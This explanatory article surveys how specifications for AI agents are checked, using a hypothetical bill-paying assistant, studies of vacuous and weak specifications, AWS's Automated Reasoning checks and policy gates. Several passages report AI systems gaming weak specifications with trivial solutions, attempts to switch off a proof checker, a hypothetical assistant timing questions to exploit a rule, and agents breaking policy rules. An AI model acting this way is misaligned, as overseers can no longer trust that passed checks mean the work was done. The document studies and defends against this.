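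A check for contradictions did not reveal this because the rules clash only under some inputs. The proofs did not reveal it because they used the rules for the parts as premises, and impossible premises make a conclusion easier to prove. Gacek and colleagues warn that engineers trying to complete a proof may change their rules until nobody can implement them.

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes two ways to repair such a specification. One is to assume more about the environment, for example that the person always answers eventually. The proof then says nothing about what happens if they don't. The other is to require less of the system. The bill-payer could replace the first formula with

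always (ok → eventually pay)

so that the assistant has to pay only after approval. Software can find the clash, but the person should choose the repair.

A repair can also cause a new conflict, so the check has to run again after every change. In *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), NASA's FRET tool found that two requirements for a dressing robot, which made it communicate in several ways before confirming a command, conflicted with a third that did not. The researchers changed the requirements and repeated the check. They also note that FRET ignores the probability in a probabilistic requirement when it checks realisability, so it couldn't fully check a limit on risk such as ARIA's.

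### Rules that never apply

A specification can be realisable and still have no effect. Suppose the bank tests every new account by sending it a penny before the first bill reaches the assistant. Under the person's definition, a payee is new only if no money has gone to the account number in the past two years. Because of the penny, *new* is never true, so the formula holds however the assistant behaves, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

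A verifier can detect a vacuous pass by replacing part of the formula with something impossible and running the proof again. Here it would try

always (new → false)

which holds only if no new payee ever appears. If the model passes this as well, the original formula passed because its condition never arose.

Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, apply the idea to a set of requirements before any system exists. A requirement φ is vacuous if a simpler requirement φ̃ would do the same work alongside the other requirements, Φ:

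Φ ⇒ (φ ⇔ φ̃)

For example, one requirement might be that holding a button for more than five seconds turns on a driver aid, and another that nobody holds the button for more than three seconds. The two are consistent, but the first never has any effect.

Post and colleagues tried their check on more than 200 requirements that engineers had already reviewed, covering ten software components at the car supplier Bosch. The check showed that eight components had no vacuous requirements, found a vacuous requirement in another, and ran out of memory on the last. The vacuous requirement applied when the accelerator pedal was at 0 and the driver was braking. Another requirement put the pedal's range "between 0 and 100", and whoever formalised it had excluded 0, so the first requirement could never apply. The two were more than 60 requirements apart, which probably helped the mistake get past the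 reviewers. Finding and fixing it took about half an hour.

Vacuous passes are more common early in a project. Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification in the 1990s, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design (quoted by Post and colleagues). In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. The 20% figure summarizes their experience as verification professionals and is not a controlled count.

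*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial verifiers now routinely check for vacuity, but it finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. Someone who writes such a check has to find out separately whether it can ever fail.

### Scoring a specification against altered outputs

A rule may apply regularly and still forbid too little. Lahiri measures this with a set of tests, T, each of which pairs an input *i* with a correct output *o*. A specification S is sound for T if it accepts every correct pair:

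S(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T

To measure completeness, software changes each correct output into several wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

Both measures are necessary because a specification that accepts everything is sound but has a completeness of 0, while one that rejects everything has a completeness of 1 but is not sound. Together, the two measures approximate what the person needs, which is a specification that accepts exactly what they would accept.

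The specification for shared elements that experts had labelled "strong" is a good example. Besides forbidding duplicates, it requires that

x in result ⇒ x in both lists

For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. The table compares this specification with one that uses a two-way arrow (⇔), which also requires every shared element to be in the result.

| Result | Correct? | One-way arrow | Two-way arrow |
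|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 5 | no | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | no | accepts | rejects |
| 6 | no | rejects | rejects |
| 4, 4, 5 | no | rejects | rejects |

The one-way arrow only keeps wrong elements out, so an empty list satisfies it. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) used up to five altered outputs per test and gave this specification a score of 0.6, which it would get if it wrongly accepted two outputs out of five.

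The collection had 153 specifications, most of them written by GPT-4, and Lahiri's tool could handle 64. Its scores mostly agreed with the experts' ratings, but at least three specifications that the experts had called strong were too weak. Other disagreements came from mistakes in the tests. Somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25, for instance, so a correct specification failed. The bill-payer's saved answers can contain similar mistakes, so a failed soundness check doesn't show whether the formula or the answer is wrong.

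For the bill-payer, the "output" is a trace. Suppose the person has approved the trace "new, ask, ok, pay, –", and software alters it in four ways that the person would reject.

| Altered trace | always (new → eventually ask) | always (new → ((not pay) weak until ok)) | Both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| new, ask, pay, – | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| new, pay, ask, ok, – | accepts | rejects | rejects |
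| new, ask, pay, ok, – | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| new, – | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Completeness | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The full score covers only these four alterations. None of them involves two bills, so they can't reveal that approving the plumber's bill also releases the stranger's. Some alterations are also harmless. The person may not mind if the software adds a short delay before the question, and a good formula should accept that. Lahiri therefore recommends alterations that resemble mistakes people and AI systems make.

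### Altering the program or the specification

If a verified program already exists, software can alter the program instead of its output. If the altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied this test to 794 real programs in the verification language Dafny. It found five weak specifications in a subset analysed by hand, an average of one for every 241 lines.

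These scores are approximate. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that switches letters between upper and lower case. An exact specification scored 0.94, a weak AI-written one scored 0.36, and one that allows any result scored 0.09. The last score should have been 0, but the verifier failed to complete an unrelated part of the proof for one altered program, and that failure counted as a rejection.

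*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes a small change to the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than". It discards versions that are no stricter than the original or that make the proof trivial, and then reruns the proof on the rest. If a stricter version still passes, the original allows behaviour that the program never shows. Somebody then has to decide whether the original was meant to allow that behaviour. Of the 61 stricter versions that passed in the paper's tests, 13 were false alarms.

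A much simpler check, which needs no program, is whether the specification mentions the input and restricts every part of the output. A common beginner's specification for sorting requires only that each number in the result be no larger than the next. It never mentions the original list, so an empty list satisfies it whatever the input. The fix is to also require that the result contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

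### Faults in experts' specifications

Goldweber and colleagues examined six open-source systems that their developers had formally verified, and found ten faults in the specifications, with at least one in each system. The specification of an encryption library from Amazon Web Services would have accepted a program that returned a single zero byte for every message. The specification of a file system allowed some operations to return an error every time.

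In a system for reaching agreement between computers, three faults hid one another. Two made the specification too weak, and the third limited the attacker so heavily that the safety proof still passed. When the researchers removed that limit, the proof failed.

The programs behind at least five of the ten faults appeared to be correct, but a later version could go wrong and still pass verification. Six systems are too few to establish a general rate. Goldweber and colleagues cite an earlier study of three verified distributed systems that found 16 faults, only two of them in specifications. But people who verify software professionally wrote these specifications, so a lay principal's specification needs at least as much checking.

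### Verified programs from AI

AI systems now write both programs and specifications, and the verifier's approval can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems, ten times each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so the proof covered matters such as whether the program finishes but not whether its answer is right. The example in the method's prompt also has no postcondition, which may explain the result.

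Their own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Possible causes include a weak specification, faulty tests, and errors in the conversion to another programming language. On the second set, only 41% of the programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests also passed stricter checks, which included running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

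In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of AI solutions that had passed verification. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated specifications. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote checks to insert into correct programs. The checks scored 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for completeness. The low completeness score shows that a check can be true and still catch few mistakes, though newer models may do better.

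Tests can catch some of these weaknesses automatically. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that adds statements the verifier should be unable to prove. If the verifier proves one, the system reports the error to the model, which tries again. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote postconditions that were too weak. The verifier accepted the programs, but the tests caught the error. If the cases the bill-payer has already judged were used as tests, the same loop could repair a formula without asking the bill-payer another question.

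### When an AI searches for a solution

A weak specification does less harm when a person writes the program than when an automated search looks for any program that satisfies the specification. Someone who sets out to sort a list will normally sort it, even if the specification would also accept an empty list as output. The search could return a program that always outputs an empty list.

Bursuc and colleagues usually gave the models they tested a specification with no description in ordinary language. When a specification was too weak, the models gave trivial solutions. The researchers don't count this as cheating, because the solutions met the specification. Their software blocked real cheating, such as switching off the proof checker.

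In Vempaty's experiment, the programs without postconditions worked much better than one would expect from their proofs. The model had a description of each task, and 92.6% of all its programs passed the benchmark's standard tests. A weak specification therefore matters most when it is the only guide to what the person wants, or when the system gains by exploiting the difference between the two.

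Roy and Huang's experiments showed that a wrong formula may disagree with the right one on very few random traces, but even those few can matter. An assistant that behaves in ordinary ways might never produce one of them, but an optimiser will search for them if they save effort or money. For example, the bill-payer's rule requires the assistant to ask for approval on the day the bill arrives. A message at one minute to midnight satisfies that rule, so an assistant that scores better by interrupting people less may learn to send all its questions then.

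### When two specifications both pass

None of these checks can show which of two coherent specifications the person meant. For the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 in the TiCoder example, the specification with the two-way arrow gives 2, and one that keeps repeated elements gives 2, 2. Both are consistent, realisable and non-vacuous.

The test with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10 can't tell them apart, because neither list contains a repeated number and both specifications give 4, 5. Altering that output any number of times won't help. A test with repeated numbers would tell them apart, but only if somebody who knows what the person wants supplies the correct result. If a language model supplies it, the score measures agreement with the model's answer, which may not be what the person wants.

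"My sister and I can approve payments" has the same problem. Software can find a trace that distinguishes the two readings, in which the sister has approved a £900 bill and the person hasn't answered. But only the person can say whether the assistant should pay in that case.

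## A deployed case: company policies turned into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that combines most of the steps described so far. It turns a company's written policy into logic, then tests a chatbot's answers about the policy against that logic. AWS expects personnel and compliance teams to approve the rules, so the principal here is an organisation whose staff know their field but usually can't read logic.

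The fullest account of the product is An, Bayless and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All but one of its authors work for AWS, although the paper declares no competing interests. They ran the tests themselves, and their main dataset is not public.

### From a document to rules

Software first splits the policy document into passages. A language model turns the statements in each passage into variables and rules, and tries again if the result breaks the grammar of the logic. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines all the rules into one set. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. The logic is simpler than LTL in that each rule describes a single situation and there are no operators for time, but it can handle arithmetic.

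An and colleagues use the example of a park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits, which are worth $1 each and cost 60 cents, in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A tax of 10% applies to "the final expense". One of the rules for this policy is

isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

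Staff can review the rules with an automatic check that lists contradictory rules and unused variables. People who don't read logic can see each rule in structured English, which comes from fixed templates because a language model might change the meaning. AWS also gives them a report, described in *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, that links each rule to the sentences in the document that support it. Staff can also write test questions with answers and expected verdicts, or have a solver generate test cases.

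An and colleagues say that carefully reading every rule gives strong assurance but becomes difficult when many complex rules affect one another. Few people would read 1,467 rules with equal care, so large policies depend heavily on the tests.

### Checking an answer

Suppose a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that they don't have enough money. Three language models separately translate this exchange into premises (a senior, the low season, $35.40) and a claim (the visitor can't enter). A solver then counts how many translations support the same inference from the premises to the claim. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the verdict is "translation ambiguous", and the user sees two competing translations and a situation in which they differ.

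If the translations agree, the solver compares them with the policy. M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M contradicts P |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave open whether C is true |

There are two other verdicts, one for text that the models can't express in the policy's variables and one for text that is too long or complex. Only "valid" counts as approval.

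The chatbot's answer about the park comes out as "satisfiable" because the visitor can get in by buying credits. Without credits, the senior discount lowers the $37.50 fee to $22.50, but the processing fee and tax raise it to $35.75, 35 cents too much. With credits, the discount falls to 25% and the fee is $38.125, including the processing fee, but 15 credits cover $15 of it and cost $9. The visitor spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer on the false assumption that a smaller discount could never be worth taking.

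This result depends on what "the final expense" means. The calculation above taxes the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the $38.125 fee instead, it comes to $3.81, the visitor needs $35.94, and the chatbot was right. Having three translators doesn't help, because they translate only the question and the answer, and all three rely on the same rules, including any mistakes in them. Somebody at the park has to say what the tax applies to.

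A "valid" verdict also covers only the parts of an answer the models translated into logic. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may still return "valid", with a warning that it left out part of the text.

### Four ways to count ten mistakes

The main test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. Of these pairs, 377 were valid. The researchers made most of the other 186 by altering valid answers, for example by removing a condition or turning a "yes" into a "no". They ran each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the rules, so the test measures the product without its human review step.

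The product made 10 wrong approvals. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, their term for the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals.

| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all decisions were wrong approvals? | 10 of 1,689 | 0.6% |
| How many statements that deserved refusal got through? | 10 of 558 | 1.8% |
| How many approvals were wrong? | 10 of 179 | 5.6%, or about 1 in 18 |
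| How many valid answers won approval? | 169 of 1,131 | 14.9% |

The first figure is for the company that runs the chatbot, which wants to know how often wrong approvals will happen across thousands of conversations. An and colleagues chose it because their customers asked that question. The second measures how well the product stops bad answers. The third matters most to a person deciding whether to rely on an approved answer. The fourth shows how much work is left for somebody else.

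The first and third figures also depend on how often the chatbot is wrong in the first place. A third of the statements in this test deserved refusal. If a share q of a chatbot's answers deserve refusal and the other rates stay the same, the share of approvals that are wrong is

0.018q / (0.018q + 0.149(1 − q))

If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, about 1 approval in 160 is mistaken, and if it is wrong half the time, about 1 in 9 is. A useless checker can still score high on "soundness". If a chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, a checker that approves everything scores 99%, and one that approves nothing always scores 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score, and report the 14.9% alongside it for that reason.

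The effective sample is also smaller than 1,689, because each item was run three times and those runs are not independent. The 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four items. The researchers acknowledge that the altered answers may be unlike the mistakes chatbots actually make.

AWS's marketing uses a similar number for a different measure. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the product's general release, AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the test, the product approved 14.9% of correct responses. AWS explains in *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* that its 99% is the share of verdicts that are correct once the translation is unambiguous. That leaves out the translation step, which AWS tells customers to check first when a test fails, in *Troubleshoot and refine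 your Automated Reasoning policy*.

### What agreement between translators adds

An and colleagues also tested the product with a single translation and compared it with AI judges that read the policy document directly, without formal logic.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Two of three translations agree | 14 | 16.9% | 6.8% |
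| All three agree | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Three AI judges, all agree | 30 | 32.4% | 7.6% |

With one translation, the product did about as well as the three judges. Requiring three translations to agree removed almost two-thirds of the wrong approvals, but also almost half of the correct ones. Each check then needs three calls to a language model and takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

### The case for caution

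An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that approving a wrong answer does much more harm than failing to approve a correct one. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest, and a checker approves the answer, many people can be harmed. If the checker doesn't approve a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or a staff member can take over.

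The product approved more answers after a language model revised them using the solver's feedback. With reviewed policies from six businesses, the share approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. On the main dataset, it rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. These figures count the product's own approvals, so the 23.6% can't be read as the share of answers that were correct. When the three AI judges marked the final answers on the main dataset, they disagreed with roughly two in five of the approvals, or 10.1% of all answers. Many of those disagreements may be the judges' mistakes, because the same kind of panel approved only about a third of valid answers in the main test.

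The argument for caution is convincing for a bank with a call centre, but weaker for the bill-payer, who has no staff to take over. If an assistant referred six out of seven good payments to the bill-payer, they would probably start approving them without looking.

### What people settled in an airline's refund policy

A smaller study shows what human review can add. An and colleagues formalised the airline Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with several hours of human review. They tested both versions on 62 items from the policy's text, a language model and three people. 44 of the items deserved approval and 18 did not.

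| | Wrong approvals | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 2 of 18 | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| With review | 0 of 18 | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |

(The paper gives the rate of wrong approvals without review as 8.7%, but its own counts make it 11.1%.)

Zero errors in 18 attempts is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no errors would still be about 5% (0.85¹⁸), so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%. The reviewers also ran some of the tests while they worked and held back only about a third. If six of the 18 attempts were on held-back tests, zero errors among those six would be compatible with a rate of up to 39%. The increase in approved answers from 11 to 20 is a larger change, but it has the same weakness.

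The questions that came up during the review are more informative than the score. The policy doesn't make clear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. It also offers a possible refund if departure "is delayed by at least 5 hours", but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim. The airline's staff are better placed than an engineer to answer both questions, because neither is about logic.

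A third problem came from the way people write policies. The document starts with a general rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation produced two rules:

operated and not travelled → not refundable

denied boarding → refundable

For someone who was denied boarding on a flight that operated, the rules contradict each other, so the verdict was "impossible". A human reader assumes that the exception overrides the general rule. In this logic every rule always applies, and a new rule can never cancel what the others imply. The reviewer has to put the exception inside the general rule:

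operated and not travelled and not denied boarding → not refundable

The same must happen for every other exception. An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language for legislation that is built to handle exceptions like these.

One suggestion in AWS's troubleshooting guide fails for this reason. When a policy approves parental leave for all full-time employees but should require a year's service, the guide suggests adding a rule that denies leave to newer employees. But the existing rule would still grant them leave, so the verdict would change from "valid" to "impossible". The guide's next suggestion, to add the missing condition to the existing rule, works.

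### Automatic repairs that people approve

In June 2026, AWS added two tools that propose repairs (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One changes rules until the customer's tests pass. The other rewrites the descriptions of variables that the translators confuse. Customers see the proposed changes and their effect on each test, and nothing changes until they accept.

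The second tool suits people who don't know logic, because variable descriptions are in plain English. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. For example, a policy might have one variable for months of tenure and another for months of service, so "two years of service" could be translated using either. The tool suggests merging them and adding a note that two years means 24 months. A personnel manager can easily judge whether those changes are right.

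Repairs to rules are harder to judge, as AWS's own demonstration shows. A leave policy has four tests, and one fails because the policy grants parental leave to a part-time employee with eight months' service. The tool deletes the rule that gives leave to anyone with at least six months' service and adds a rule that part-time employees don't qualify. All four tests then pass, and AWS instructs the customer to accept the change. But unless some other rule covers full-time employees, it no longer follows from the policy that anybody qualifies. A claim that a full-time employee of ten years qualifies would be marked "satisfiable" instead of "valid". A fifth test for that employee would reveal the problem.

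AWS recommends trusting the test results over the list of changed rules, which is risky for someone with only four tests. It also warns that in making one test pass, the tool may cause others to fail or change a rule so that it departs from the source document. Customers can check for this by comparing the policy's accuracy scores before and after a repair.

Limits also need their own tests. In another example, the source document requires "12+ months" of service, and the repaired rule requires more than 12. Most people would read "12+" as including 12, but the rule excludes an employee with exactly 12 months' service. This rule, too, looks right in structured English, and a reviewer would probably notice the mistake only with a test for exactly 12 months.

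### Evidence from outside Amazon

There is little outside evidence about the product. In *The cure?* (2025), tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS products, describes trying it on a handful of questions about an imaginary insurer that covers damage by vampires and zombies. The product labelled a correct answer about 51 zombies "valid" in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. tecRacer says the data were the same, although the printed question has "hold" in one run and "held" in the other. The product labelled an answer that approved cover for "some" vampires and zombies "impossible", and a version with exact numbers "satisfiable". The trial is too small to give an error rate, but it fits An and colleagues' finding that the product often withholds approval.

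*PolicyGuard* (2026) supports the view that unclear wording is a large part of the problem. It describes a different system that checks contracts against company policies. Replacing vague policy language with explicit conditions raised the system's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, while giving the model a more structured way to reason made no meaningful difference.

### Subject experts and everyone else

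People who know a policy can do some of the work without learning logic, such as deciding what an unclear sentence means, describing variables in ordinary words, and supplying test cases with the right answers. The airline study suggests that this work improves the rules. It doesn't show that they can do all of it alone, because An and colleagues don't say who the reviewers were or whether they knew logic. The study also didn't measure how often a personnel manager notices a mistake in a rule written in structured English. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people were no better at judging specifications written in English than ones written in symbols.

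Byron Cook, one of the paper's authors, treats the problem as unsolved. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), he says one of the biggest challenges is letting everyone build and understand specifications without specialist knowledge. Another is that groups find it hard to agree on rules and what they mean, which Cook has seen within Amazon.

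None of these studies asked members of the public to specify their own wishes, and a company has several advantages over an individual. It starts with a written policy, often checked by lawyers. It can spend several hours on a review because thousands of customers will use the result, and it has the authority to decide what an unclear sentence means. The bill-payer starts with eight words and would have to do the same review for a single account. A bank could do most of the review for all its customers, as with the form for new payees, but each customer would still have to check that the bank's rules fit their own case.

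The bill-payer also needs control over payments, but Automated Reasoning checks evaluate only statements. AWS has begun to extend the approach to actions with Greenlight, a service that turns company policies into limits on what AI agents may do, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

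## What a passed check guarantees about the AI's behaviour

Suppose the bill-payer has accepted the formula for new payees, software has found no fault in it, and a verifier reports a pass. How much the pass guarantees depends on what the verifier examined. The verifier may have checked the assistant's neural network, a program that an AI wrote, a plan for the month's payments, or each payment just before the money leaves.

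| What the verifier checks | What a pass covers | How far the methods had got by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A network's weights | Every input in a stated range | Image classifiers and small controllers |
| Code | Every run of the code, if everything around it behaves as assumed | 123 open-source libraries and a small operating-system kernel |
| A plan | Every outcome that the environment model allows | Robots in small, fully described worlds |
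| Each action | One action, judged on the facts available at that moment | Commercial products |

### A network's weights

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the annual contest for tools that prove properties of such networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property takes one picture of a handwritten digit, x, and requires that small changes to its pixels never change the network's answer:

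|x′ − x| ≤ ε ⇒ answer(x′) = answer(x)

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A proof covers every picture x′ in that range, far more than anyone could test. But these pictures are all near-copies of one picture, and the formula doesn't require the AI's answer to be correct.

Thirteen tools for verifying neural networks competed in 2026. The problems included networks that help aircraft avoid collisions and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Hatfield-Dodds objects that language models are far too large for these tools. Verifying that the bill-payer "asks before paying a stranger" would also require a formula that picks out, from all possible texts, the ones that are bills from strangers, and nobody has one.

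Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, while a computer rounds them. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the specification by a small tolerance, so the judges could in principle count one tool as right for proving a property and another as right for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool still earned points, but the result no longer counted against a tool that had proved the property. Hatfield-Dodds dismisses proofs about exact numbers as irrelevant to real networks. That seems too harsh when a proof leaves a wide margin, because rounding errors are usually tiny, but the concern is fair in borderline cases.

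### Code that an AI wrote

Current methods are well able to verify the small program between the assistant and the bank. Besides the large projects of 2026, Lahiri describes a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of common data structures, such as linked lists.

Formally verified systems can still have bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, and the search took more than eight months.

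| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
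| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row is a success for verification, since mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The bugs in the verified systems were concentrated in the code that connects the verified code to everything else, which is typically only a few hundred lines long. The bill-payer's system has such connecting code too. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, that code may send the payment again, so two payments leave the account even though the verified program approved only one.

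Three research prototypes can't establish how bugs are distributed in general, and with a lay principal, specifications would probably account for a larger share.

### A plan

A verifier can also check a plan before the AI carries it out, or software can construct a plan that satisfies the specification. This works well if the environment model is small and complete, as it was in the robot test by Bayat's team.

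Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that such methods need an explicit, finite model and may have to search all of it, which is impractical in a large and changing world. An AI can learn a model from experience instead, but that model is least reliable where the AI has been least often. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has learned the main corridor of a warehouse and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there.

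Delgrange wants the verifier to keep measuring how well the model fits the world, and to mark such a route as uncertified. Another idea is to accept a new plan only if it does better under every model that fits the data. So far, this second approach needs a lot of data and works only in small settings. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a working system.

The bill-payer's assistant might prove that, if a salary arrives on 28 February, its plan for March never takes the balance below £200. If the employer pays late, the proof is still sound, but the rent takes the balance to £50. The remedy is to check each payment again, against the actual balance, when the assistant tries to make it.

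### Each action, against written rules

Software that checks each action is often called a gate, and the rules it enforces are called a policy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial gate in March. The gate intercepts every request an agent makes through it to use a tool, such as a payment service, and refuses any request that no rule permits.

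AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how customers can write the rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar, a language for permissions. Software then checks that each rule mentions only tools and inputs that exist, and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict one another. One example is a refund rule that requires customers to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", when the writer meant "or".

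The software can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule gives bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and somebody narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused, even though the extra condition makes the new rule look stricter. The software labels the change "more permissive", which is probably more useful to a non-expert than the rule itself. AWS says that auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar, but it offers no test of this, and the capture-the-flag experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

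Cedar judges each request on its own, so the requirement that approval must come before payment is beyond it unless another program keeps track of approvals. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension, released in August, for rules about earlier events, counts and running totals. These would suit the bill-payer's approvals and the limit of £30 a month for small bills, but some details need care:

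- According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, such rules look back over the same session. If the assistant starts a new session for each bill, the £30 total starts again from zero each time.
- Suppose an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once and the limit is $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. The two rules differ by one word.
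- Cedar's automatic analysis doesn't work on rules about history, so the checks for contradictory or empty rules are lost.
- Dogwood can't yet require that something eventually happens. It can stop a payment that nobody has approved, but it can't make the assistant ask for approval.

Academic systems differ mainly in how much they leave to a language model. *Sapien* (2026) checks whole sequences of tool calls but passes some conditions to a language model, so a pass on those conditions is the model's judgement. *interwhen* (2026) can prove that a checker's code matches a formal specification, but a language model writes that specification from the policy, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

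### What the gates stop

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote gates by hand for three kinds of agent. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) counted how often the agents broke rules that were in their instructions and that a gate could enforce.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, no gate | Task success, no gate | Task success, with gate |
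|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline bookings | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Voice assistant in a car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the gate, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the gate blocks exactly the actions the researchers counted as violations. The improvements in task success were statistically significant only for the car and the medical records. Hong and colleagues suggest that the explanation given with each refusal lets the agent try a permitted way of doing the task. Newer models probably break fewer rules, but even a rare violation matters if the payment is large.

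A gate could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements analysed, and all but five of those 93 needed only simple checks. The other 33 involved matters such as tone, invented facts, or whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. Requirements that anyone can check are uncommon. Of 80 published safety and security tests for agents, 85% stated none, and the five that gave an agent general rules of this kind were all for specialised agents. It helps that the bill-payer's assistant is also specialised.

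Automatic translation of the policy gives more mixed results. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and simple software to repair or reject faulty ones. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of changes to bookings or orders that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop agent. The airline agent also made a third as many changes. Of the shop agent's 40 remaining violations, 21 involved two requirements that had never become rules.

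The airline's starting figure depends on how one reads its policy, which requires the customer's confirmation. Yu and colleagues counted each "yes" as covering one change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the starting figure is 36.8%.

### What else the gates stop

A bad translation can make a gate refuse legitimate work. Yu and colleagues used a policy that required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translation banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when an agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check, but a replay on records of earlier conversations showed that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. In another case, an instruction to identify the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers. The software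 repaired that rule automatically.

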